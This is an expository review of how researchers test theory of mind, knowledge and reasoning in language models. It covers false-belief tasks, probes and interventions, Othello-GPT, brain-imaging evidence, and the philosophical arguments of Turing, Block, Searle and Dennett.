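# Studying theory of mind, knowledge and reasoning in language models through what they say

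## What the question means and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Its output is ordinary language, so researchers can give it many of the written tasks that psychologists give to children and adults, such as stories about what a character believes, questions of fact, and puzzles that take several steps. They use these tasks to look for knowledge, reasoning and theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to use them to predict what others will do. Researchers disagree about what the results show, mostly because a test records only the model's answers, and the interesting claims are about the process that produced them.

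*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives a version of the standard theory of mind example. Sally puts her sandwich on the table while Anne watches. Sally leaves the room, and Anne moves the sandwich under the couch. The question is where Sally will look for it when she comes back. To answer correctly that she will look on the table, a person has to set aside the sandwich's real location and go by what Sally last saw.

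Large current models usually give the correct answer, "table", too, but quite different processes could produce it. The model might track what Sally believes separately from where the sandwich is. It might reproduce an answer from its training text, since such stories and their solutions are all over the internet, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Or it might follow a rough rule that happens to work here, such as naming the place that the story mentions first.

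### How a language model arrives at a word

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, punctuation marks, or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number. Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The numbers the network computes at each layer are its activations, and they differ from text to text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how each layer computes, and they stay fixed afterwards.

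In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network processes each token's vector separately. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Attention consists of several units, called heads, that run in parallel. Each head has its own learned way of selecting which earlier tokens to draw on and what information to take from them, so one head might connect a pronoun to a name while another does something unrelated.

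After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model given "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". To write a longer text, the program picks a token with a relatively high probability, appends it and runs the model again. Each prediction depends only on the last token's vector at the last layer, so any information in the Sally story that affects the answer must reach that vector. If the model tracks Sally's belief, there is a trace of it in the activations that produce that vector.

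Training sets the parameters. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in existing passages, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each prediction to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but often handles questions poorly. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses, often followed by a stage in which human raters mark the responses they prefer. Reasoning models are also trained to produce intermediate text before the final answer, which improves their results on many tasks involving logic.

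### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Hu and colleagues observe that cognitive scientists use "theory of mind" in two ways. It can refer to the fact that people go from an observed action, A, to a mental state behind it, M. It can also refer to a claim about how they do so, classically that they hold something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions and use it to reason back from an action to the mental state. Here f is the process that takes people from A to M, and f′ and M′ are the model's process and output. "The model has theory of mind" may mean that M′ = M (a behaviour match), that f′ = f (a computation match) or, on the most demanding reading, that f′ = f and f is also theory-like. Showing that M′ = M on some set of stories does not settle anything about f′. Psychologists also disagree about what f is, so there is no agreed process for f′ to match. Some hold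 that people simulate the other person's situation with their own decision-making.

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 with a story about a boy, Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out. Van Duijn and colleagues report that in the original study, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, while 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did. The task works because Maxi falsely believes the chocolate is still in the blue cupboard. If his belief were true, a child could answer correctly just by reporting where the chocolate is. In the Sally version, the experimenter also asks where the sandwich really is, to check that the child has followed the story.

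For language models the task usually becomes a written passage, often with an unfinished last sentence. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues ran 41 models on passages from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022). In each passage one character puts an object in a start location and another moves it to an end location. The first character is absent during the move in the false-belief version and present in the true-belief version. The true-belief version is needed as a control, because a model that always named the start location would get every false-belief passage right without tracking anyone's belief.

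The set has 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. Besides the character's presence, the researchers varied which location the text mentions first, which it mentions last, and whether the final sentence states the belief explicitly ("John thinks the book is in the") or implies it through an action ("John looks for the book in the"). Each location occurs exactly twice. A rule such as "name the place mentioned last" therefore gives the right answer for half the passages, which is chance level.

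### Knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the traditional definition, under which a person knows that p if p is true, the person believes p, and the person is justified in believing it. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses, such as when a man feels certain for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does. Most philosophers now think that these three conditions are not enough for knowledge. In a case from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot and find real water under a rock. Their belief was justified, but it was true only by luck. Some philosophers also accept a weaker sense of "know" that requires only true belief. One might use this sense when asking how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria and simply counting the right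 answers.

Most tests of language models count knowledge in this lighter way. A model passes if it completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". But Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that the same model may complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg", which makes it unclear whether the first answer showed knowledge. They restate five philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models. They count a model as believing p when it gives p high confidence relative to the alternatives (Berlin against Hamburg, say). The comparison is needed because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence.

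| Knowledge as | What it would take in a model, for a true p |
|---|---|
| True belief within a coherent system | The model believes p and everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that implies the opposite |
| Justified true belief | The model believes p, and people can at least partly interpret its grounds |
| A basic state, not built out of belief | The model holds p in some "knowledge bank" from which known propositions can come out |
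| Belief arising from intellectual virtue | The model believes p, and only an aim at the truth brought this about |
| Belief that supports correct predictions | The model probably believes p and its relevant consequences, and these are true too |

No human meets the definition in the first row, because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The definition in the last row is easier to test. For example, if a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, a researcher can ask it where he lives. Applying the three definitions in between requires evidence of how the model reached its answer, which a count of right answers does not provide.

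### Reasoning

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mondorf and Plank (2024) define reasoning as the process of drawing conclusions from available information, usually a set of premises. Because reasoning is a process, they separate the accuracy of the conclusions from how a system reaches them.

Philosophers disagree about how much inference must involve. Paul Boghossian's "Taking Condition" requires thinkers to take their premises to support the conclusion, and to draw it for that reason. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, rejects this requirement, arguing that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily gain by inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a less demanding account in *Inferential Transitions*, which describes inference as a transition between mental representations, guided by rules built into the system's architecture. Boghossian's condition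 is hard to test for even in people, but under the less demanding account researchers can look in a model for intermediate representations and rule-like steps between them.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, denies that models reason. Højer describes a model as a learned mapping, κ, from a context x to a probability distribution over the next token, and holds that nothing in its training enforces logic. Højer still gives two conditions for logical consistency. If t rewrites x without changing its logic, the distance between κ(·|x) and κ(·|t(x)) should stay below some small ε. If y follows from x by a rule such as modus ponens (from "if p then q" and "p", conclude "q"), κ(y|x) should be at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. Both can be measured in principle, but Højer holds that a good score would show only that the mapping is stable.

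*Language and Thought* (2025) takes the opposite view, judging models by how broadly they succeed. It argues that they draw sensible conclusions from descriptions of situations across a wide range of domains, in a way that goes beyond memorisation. The two positions differ over the definition at least as much as over the evidence. Højer's appeal to training is also weaker than it looks. Herrmann and Levinstein answer a similar argument about belief by noting that what a system was optimised for does not determine how it succeeds. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they track the truth in some domains. Likewise, training on next-token prediction may or may not have produced rule-following machinery.

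### Four kinds of language behaviour

Language behaviour is everything an outsider can observe a model doing with words. The most familiar kind is an answer to a question, such as "on the table". Any model with a text interface will give one, but a wrong answer may mean only that the model handled the question's format badly.

Measuring word probabilities avoids some of that trouble. The researcher stops the text at "Sally will look for the sandwich on the" and reads the probability the model assigns to each possible continuation. This also works for base models, and it can reveal a competence (an underlying ability) that doesn't show in the model's performance on a direct question.

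Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces on the way to its answer, such as "Sally was out of the room, so she did not see the move." Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what actually produced the answer, and a reader cannot judge that from the text alone. A model can also make statements about itself, for example about how sure it is. These count as introspection only if they draw on access to its inner states that an observer of its behaviour lacks. Without such access, a model could still produce them from what people typically write about themselves.

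Researchers usually compare the probabilities of two words using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between them. Suppose a model gives the start location a probability of 0.6 and the end location 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other words. The ratio is 3, and ln 3 is about 1.1. Swapping the two probabilities gives −1.1, and equal probabilities give 0. A positive value means that the start location has the higher probability, which is correct in a false-belief passage and wrong in a true-belief one. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) uses logarithms to base 2, which gives 1.58 for the same example. The base does not affect the sign, but sizes are comparable only when the base is the same.

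The log-odds depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.003 and 0.001 also give 1.1, even though such a model assigns almost all its probability to other words. Scoring only the sign discards more information, since a split of 0.51 to 0.49 then counts as fully correct. Trott and colleagues therefore also test for sensitivity, meaning whether a model's log-odds shift systematically between the true-belief and false-belief versions.

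### Evidence from inside the model

Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. At the behavioural level, researchers score the model's output without examining its internals. At the representational level, they ask what information its activations encode. At the mechanistic level, they ask whether the model uses that information to produce its output.

The main tool at the representational level is the probe, a small classifier, separate from the model, that is trained to detect a property from the model's activations. For the Sally task, a researcher would run many stories through the model, record the activations at one layer, and label each recording with where the character believes the object is. The probe is trained on some of these recordings and tested on the rest, with only the activations as input. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain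 scan alone whether someone believes a claim. If one probe can identify the character's belief and another the object's real location in stories where the two differ, then the activations contain the distinction that the task tests.

A probe's success can mislead, however, because a powerful probe may learn the task itself. Suppose the activations encode only who was in the room at each moment and where the sandwich was. A large probe could compute Sally's belief from this information even though the model never did. Linear probes, which only weight and add up numbers, carry less of this risk. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a small model that researchers trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes recovered the state of the board from the model's activations, but the probes may have computed it themselves. Later work recovered it with linear probes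 by labelling the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

Even a faultless probe may find information that the model doesn't use. For example, Sally's belief might be readable from a model's activations even though the model's answer comes from a rule about word order. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore include use among their four requirements for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity.

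An intervention tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The researcher can remove some activations, patch in activations from a run on a different text, or steer them along a direction found by a probe. In the Othello model, researchers edited the internal representation of the board, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one.

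In one version of the Sally story, she watches Anne move the sandwich from the table to the couch, so she should look for it on the couch. If the model relies on an internal encoding of Sally's belief, changing that encoding back to the table should change its answer about where Sally will look, but not its answer about where the sandwich is. Checking the second answer matters because a crude enough disturbance will change almost any answer. Such experiments need access to a model's parameters, so most have been limited to small models and narrow tasks.

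## Why language has been a productive place to study thinking in models

Much of the appeal of language is practical, but there is also a theoretical argument that a model can predict text better if it keeps track of what writers believe and want.

### What words make easy

A reader can judge whether the claim in a sentence is true or false. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) quotes two GPT-3 continuations in which a character called Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected both to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration before, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to fall first, and then explained why this was wrong. A reader who knows some school physics can check the claim about falling objects and judge whether each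 Pat was given a plausible belief. Errors are just as easy to see. In another GPT-3 continuation, a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died recalls that she always made it for them in childhood.

Many tests designed for people are already in words, so researchers can use them on language models almost unchanged. The wug test of 1958 asks for the plural of an invented noun. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses a version that begins "First, there was one trult. Now there are two" and should continue with "trults". Because the noun is new, the model cannot have memorised its plural. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) reuses the stories that neuroscientists use to find the brain areas for theory of mind. Ten are about people with false beliefs, and ten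 are about outdated photographs, maps or signs. The drawback is that well-known tests, like the Sally story, also appear in training text.

Written tests are also easy to vary. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) built 46 tasks out of matched pairs, in which a small change to the text changes the correct answer. In one pair, Ali has just won or just lost the competition, so he feels joyful or sad. In another, 86 + 15 becomes 86 + 16. Length and format stay the same, so a model that gets both versions right must be responding to the fact that changed. Changing one fact in a film would usually mean changing much else in the picture.

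Researchers can also quickly see what an internal change has done by reading what the model writes afterwards. In a 2017 experiment described by Andreas, Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. They found a single unit whose activation predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. When they fixed that unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews accordingly. AlKhamissi and colleagues identified the 1% of units in the model Mistral that responded most selectively to sentences. With those units disabled, the model continued "The quick brown fox" with little more than "fool" repeated. When they disabled an equal number of random units instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

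### Text has authors

People write text, and they have beliefs and aims when they do. Andreas argues from this that next-word prediction rewards a model for inferring what an author believes and wants. He describes the production of text in three steps, where "~" means "drawn from":

- (B, D) ~ p_agent: an author comes with beliefs B and desires D.
- I ~ p_intention(· | B, D): the author forms an intention to communicate something.
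- U ~ p_utterance(· | I): the author puts the intention into words.

A model in training sees only U. But suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few writers believe this, so general facts about rutabagas are little help with the next word. A good prediction depends on what else someone with this belief would be likely to think. In probability terms, if *a* stands for a possible author, with particular beliefs and desires, then

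p(next word | text) = Σₐ p(next word | a, text) × p(a | text).

The last factor is the probability of each kind of author, given the text so far. A perfect predictor must produce the same numbers as this sum, but the formula does not imply that it must compute them by representing authors.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, A, a third believed another, B, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. Each article listed ten propositions that its author believed. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed both sets. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the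 network from the average state for A articles, 89% of its output was A-type.

The network as a whole had no coherent view of its toy world, since one article could contradict the next. Andreas concludes that such a model is not itself an A-type believer but can act like one for the length of a document. He claims only that real models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and characters, and that these representations influence the text they generate next. The encyclopedia supports this claim only for a very simple case, with three types of author and lists of facts. Real authors differ in many more ways, and a model might predict their text quite well from style and topic alone. The argument gives researchers a reason to look for belief-like representations in real models, but it doesn't establish that they are there.

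### Othello and taxi routes

Networks that do not produce language take more work to study because their output is not readable text. The best-studied example is Othello-GPT, a small Othello model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) gave it the same general design as a language model but a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board.

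After training on 20 million randomly generated Othello games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. Memorising games could not explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on unseen games. Othello has four possible opening moves, so this exclusion removed a quarter of all possible games.

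Legal moves in Othello depend on which discs are where, but the model outputs only squares. To find out whether it kept track of the discs, Li and colleagues had to train probes on its activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes never got below a 20% error rate, not much better than probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network, so it was unlikely that they were working out the board entirely by themselves.

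Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes did poorly on Othello-GPT because they were trained to predict the colour of each disc. The model instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), so a disc that stays black switches between the two when the turn passes. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's, and a linear probe cannot compute this either-or pattern. With the squares relabelled "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for colours.

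The new labels also made interventions simpler. Li and colleagues had changed the model's internal board by adjusting its activations in many small steps. Nanda and colleagues just added the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and wrong moves as errors. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10.

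Even so, the internal board does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often identified the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may also use shortcuts late in the game, when most of the few empty squares are legal moves. The basic finding also holds in other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello and used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

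Vafa and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in 2024. A model trained on taxi routes through Manhattan predicted turns almost perfectly, but the street map implied by its predictions was incoherent. Scoring each turn separately had hidden this because it didn't test whether the turns fit together into a possible map.

Researchers studying a language model do not have to guess at the categories in the same way. A passage that ends "John thinks the book is in the" already names the concept of interest, and the model's next word gives the answer. But reading that answer does not reveal much about how the activations encode it. A probe for a character's belief may fail, as the probes for black discs did, because the model divides things up differently from the researcher. A run of correct answers also does not show that they come from one coherent picture of a situation, as the taxi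 model illustrates. Games even have an advantage over text, because researchers know the exact state of an Othello board after every move, whereas nobody has a complete record of what the author of a text believed.

### The objection from neuroscience

In adults, language and thought rely on largely different parts of the brain, so a system that is good at one may not be good at the other. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, warn of two fallacies that come from conflating the two. One is to assume that whatever produces good language must also be good at thinking. People did this even with Eliza, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, and the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 relies on the same link between conversation and thought. The other is to assume that a model that reasons poorly must also be a poor model of language.

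Mahowald and colleagues separate two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, such as knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", although the nearest noun is singular, and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is acceptable although "a days" is not. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social reasoning, none of which is specific to language. In 2024 they judged that models were close to human level in formal competence in English but still patchy in functional competence. The gap in scores may have narrowed since. The six models that Han and colleagues tested averaged 85% on language tasks and 81% on physical reasoning, though the researchers kept only tasks that models could do reasonably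 well.

The distinction rests on evidence about the brain. Reading, listening, speaking and writing all engage a set of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, which neuroscientists call the language network. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested whether logical reasoning engages it too. They scanned 29 adults with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They first located each person's language network by comparing activity during sentences with activity during lists of non-words. Subsets of the participants then did three kinds of reasoning task, each with a control condition that required less reasoning:

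- **Induction** (17 people): work out the rule that turns one list of numbers into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7]. In the control condition, people applied a rule that they had been told.
- **Deduction** (23 people): judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. The harder problems required reasoning backwards ("If the block is large, then it is not yellow. The block is yellow. So, the block is not large"). The easier ones applied the "if" sentence directly.
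- **Matrix reasoning** (17 people): find the odd one out among four geometric patterns, with simpler patterns as the control.

The language network responded much more to sentences than to non-words, a difference of 1.55 percent in the fMRI signal. Its response did not detectably change with harder deductions (−0.04) or harder patterns (0.15, not statistically significant). Induction produced a small but reliable increase of 0.26, so the paper's conclusion that logical reasoning does not engage the language network is slightly too strong for that task. Induction and matrix reasoning strongly engaged the multiple demand network, a set of areas that respond to many kinds of mentally demanding task. Deduction engaged other frontal and parietal areas instead.

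Kean and colleagues also tested two men, S.A. and G.S., with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Both performed at or near chance on several grammar tests and had trouble, for example, working out who did what in "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. discovered 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. 39 of 40, which did not differ significantly from the scores of 40 people of similar age. On a matrix test, both scored about two standard deviations above the average for their age. Two patients is a very small sample, and neither took a purely deductive test, because the syllogisms were verbal. But the men could still reason with most of the language network damaged, which is evidence that a scan cannot provide, because a brain area can be active during a task without being necessary for it.

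The evidence on whether theory of mind and language use the same brain areas took longer to sort out. *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network* (Shain, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) examined scans of 151 people. All the core language areas responded more to stories about false beliefs than to control stories, but most of the difference came from the language of the stories, and it did not appear in a theory-of-mind task without words. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, a study of 43 people, used silent films and animations as well as stories. Activity in the brain's theory-of-mind network tracked what characters were thinking whether or not there were any words. Similarly, if two matched stories written for a model differ in wording as well as in belief, a difference in the model's internal activity may have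 nothing to do with belief.

The brain evidence doesn't rule out testing reasoning through language. Kean and colleagues' participants read their syllogisms, and the language network responded to both easy and hard ones about as strongly as to ordinary sentences. Participants took in the problems by reading, while other brain areas did the extra work that the harder deductions required. But the evidence does undermine any inference from fluent, grammatical text to good reasoning. Tests of a model therefore have to score whether its conclusion follows or, for theory of mind, whether its answer fits the character's belief.

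### Does the same split appear in models?

The human results do not settle how a language model is organised. Both patients lost their language as adults, long after they had learned to reason, and Kean and colleagues leave open whether children need language to acquire logic. A text-only model also learns everything from text, whereas people learn by seeing and acting too. Researchers can give a person with aphasia a puzzle made of shapes, but such a model receives every problem in words. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that disabling the units it needs to understand sentences therefore leaves it unable to do any task. Without a direct equivalent of the aphasia experiment, researchers have looked for separate units inside models instead.

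AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the neuroscientists' method to 18 models. They ran 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words through each model and ranked its units by how much more strongly they responded to sentences than to non-words. Disabling the top-ranked 0.125% of units clearly reduced scores on language tests in the ten models they examined, while disabling random units had little effect. The method worked less well for other abilities. Only four of ten models had units that mattered specifically for theory of mind, and only three had such units for demanding reasoning.

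Hanna and colleagues doubt that these units amount to a language network. Some units in a language model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so a method that looks for large activation differences is likely to select them. Setting these units to zero can severely impair a model, whatever their function. Also, damage from removing a unit shows at most that the model needs it, not that the researchers have found everything a task requires.

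They looked for circuits instead. A circuit is a small part of the network that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model, even when everything outside it receives activations from a different input. They measured this by

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m is the whole model's score, m_C is the score with only the circuit intact, and m_∅ is the score with nothing intact. A circuit had to reach 0.85. The researchers found circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in five models, and compared them by dividing the number of connections that two circuits shared by the total number in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between formal tasks and 0.11 between formal and functional ones, so there was no sign of a single network for grammar. But when they used one task's circuit to do another task, formal and functional tasks fell into separate groups. The circuits for different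 grammatical tasks seem to do similar work with mostly different parts. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning, because the models were generally poor at it.

Han and colleagues found a much clearer separation in larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They estimated each neuron's importance for a task by multiplying how much its activation differed between the two versions of a matched pair by how sensitive the answer was to that activation. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. To check that these neurons affected the answers, they swapped in the activations from the other version of the problem.

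| Domain of the altered neurons | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Shared vocabulary could explain part of this pattern, since social problems mention people and physical problems mention objects. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that could handle such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed the division between language and everything else, but not the divisions among the three kinds of reasoning.

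The result for language is narrower than it looks, because the method selects only neurons that differ between two versions of a problem. In a grammar pair, for example, these are the neurons that distinguish singular from plural. The comparison leaves out neurons that help the model read both versions in the same way. The low figure in the first row is therefore compatible with AlKhamissi and colleagues' observation that a model without its sentence-reading units can do nothing, and it does not show that models can reason without reading. "Social reasoning" is also a broad category. Only two of its nine tasks concern beliefs and goals, and the others cover emotions, relationships and social norms. A narrower study, *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), reports evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics, the use of context to work out what a speaker means, share mechanisms in models.

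How specialised a set of units appears also depends on how many units the researcher includes. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), disabling the 0.5% of units most responsive to grammar lowered scores on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. With 5% of units disabled, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so most of the damage no longer depended on which units were chosen. The results also depend on how researchers measure a unit's importance. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), researchers looked for units specific to English and to Chinese in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but disabling the English units had a clear selective effect in only five. Most models had some language-specific structure, but which language it favoured and how clear the separation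 was changed with the definition of an important unit.

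## What behaviour can and cannot establish about what is inside

Most of the evidence about language models still comes from their answers. Decades before a machine could hold a conversation, philosophers began arguing about how much a machine's answers can show about what is inside it. The same arguments come up whenever a model passes a psychological test.

### Turing's test and Block's machine

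In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a practical test to stand in for the question of whether machines can think. A machine in one room and a person in another exchange typed messages with a judge in a third room for a fixed time. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block, in a chapter among the readings for edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, treats the test as a behaviourist definition of intelligence, meaning one that refers only to what a system does. Read that way, the argument is short:

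- Whether something is intelligent depends only on how it behaves, or would behave.
- A machine that passes the test behaves in conversation as an intelligent person would.
- So a machine that passes the test is intelligent.

Van Duijn and colleagues report that current language models can pass the Turing test, so the dispute is now about whether behaviour is all that matters.

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it is not. He imagined a very large team of programmers who write down every possible conversation of a certain length, say an hour, in which one side always replies sensibly. The machine stores them all. When the judge types something, it finds a stored conversation that begins in exactly the same way and sends the next line. Block's argument runs as follows:

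- Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so such a machine is logically possible.
- It has a sensible reply to anything the judge types, so it passes.
- It only finds a line and copies it, which takes no intelligence. Any intelligence in the replies came from the programmers.
- So a machine can pass without being intelligent, and intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

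Block called this conclusion psychologism. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as the starting point of many classes in the philosophy of AI. Psychologism holds that internal processing matters but does not specify which kind is right.

Someone can still maintain that the lookup machine is intelligent. Block describes philosophers who would say that their best friend would be no less intelligent if his head turned out to be full of tiny people running his body, because his actual and potential behaviour would be the same. Block intends the lookup machine to make that answer hard to accept.

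### Can a language model be a lookup table?

Block's machine could never exist because its table of conversations would be too large. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table for conversations of only 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10,000^100 = 10^400 entries. Scott Aaronson similarly argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that a table of every conversation people could realistically have would be finite, but would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation and would not fit inside the observed universe.

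Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because behaviourists were making a claim about what "intelligent" means, and one conceivable counterexample can refute a definition. This answer is much less effective against the weaker claim that passing a long and varied test is good evidence of intelligence. Evidence only has to favour one real possibility over others, so it doesn't have to rule out a table of 10^400 entries, which could not actually exist.

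A language model cannot store a reply to every possible conversation. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has only 70 billion parameters. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a simpler reason to look for something other than a table. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, so a system that gets new cases right must be doing more than looking them up.

However, a test is far smaller than the set of all conversations. A table of answers to the 192 false-belief passages that Trott and colleagues used would need only 192 rows, which any large model could store. A model could therefore be too small to be Block's machine in general and still answer a famous test from a stored table, as that machine would.

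Many methods also lie between a table and the ability that a researcher has in mind. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* proposes a score that would identify a table. A table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂ m / (m × b). With 1,024 entries of 100 bits, the score is 10 / 102,400, or about 0.0001, and larger tables score even lower. But a rule such as "name the place that the story mentions first" takes almost no storage and applies to endless new stories, so compactness alone doesn't show that a model tracks beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, in which researchers found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of small rules, each covering a narrow pattern of numbers.

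### Searle's room and Dennett's stance

Block's complaint is about one crude way of producing answers, and a better program might escape it. John Searle's argument of 1980 applies to every program. In his Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese sits with a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols. Questions come in, the person follows the rules, and fluent answers go out. The argument can be set out like this:

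- A computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to rules.
- The person in the room does the same and understands no Chinese.
- So manipulating symbols according to rules is not enough for understanding.

A common objection, which Searle himself discussed, is that the person is only one part of the system and the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book, do all the work in their head and still not understand Chinese. His critics think this assumes what he needs to prove.

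Van Duijn and colleagues describe more recent replies about meaning. One is that the meaning of a term like "justice" or "prime number" lies largely in its relations to other words, which a model can learn from text. Another is that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name, and a model trained on that community's text may be able to refer to it in the same way.

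If Searle is right, no test score could show that a model understands what it writes, and neither could any discovery about its program. But his argument doesn't affect most of the questions experimenters ask. A model might keep a separate record of where Sally thinks her sandwich is, or it might follow a rule about word order. Researchers can try to find out which of these programs a model runs without settling whether either amounts to understanding.

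Daniel Dennett took nearly the opposite view from Searle. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he described three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, and the design stance uses what the system was built to do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This is the practical way to play against a chess computer, since nobody can follow its circuits during a game. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and across a wide range of cases, the system really has beliefs, and no further fact inside it has to be checked first.

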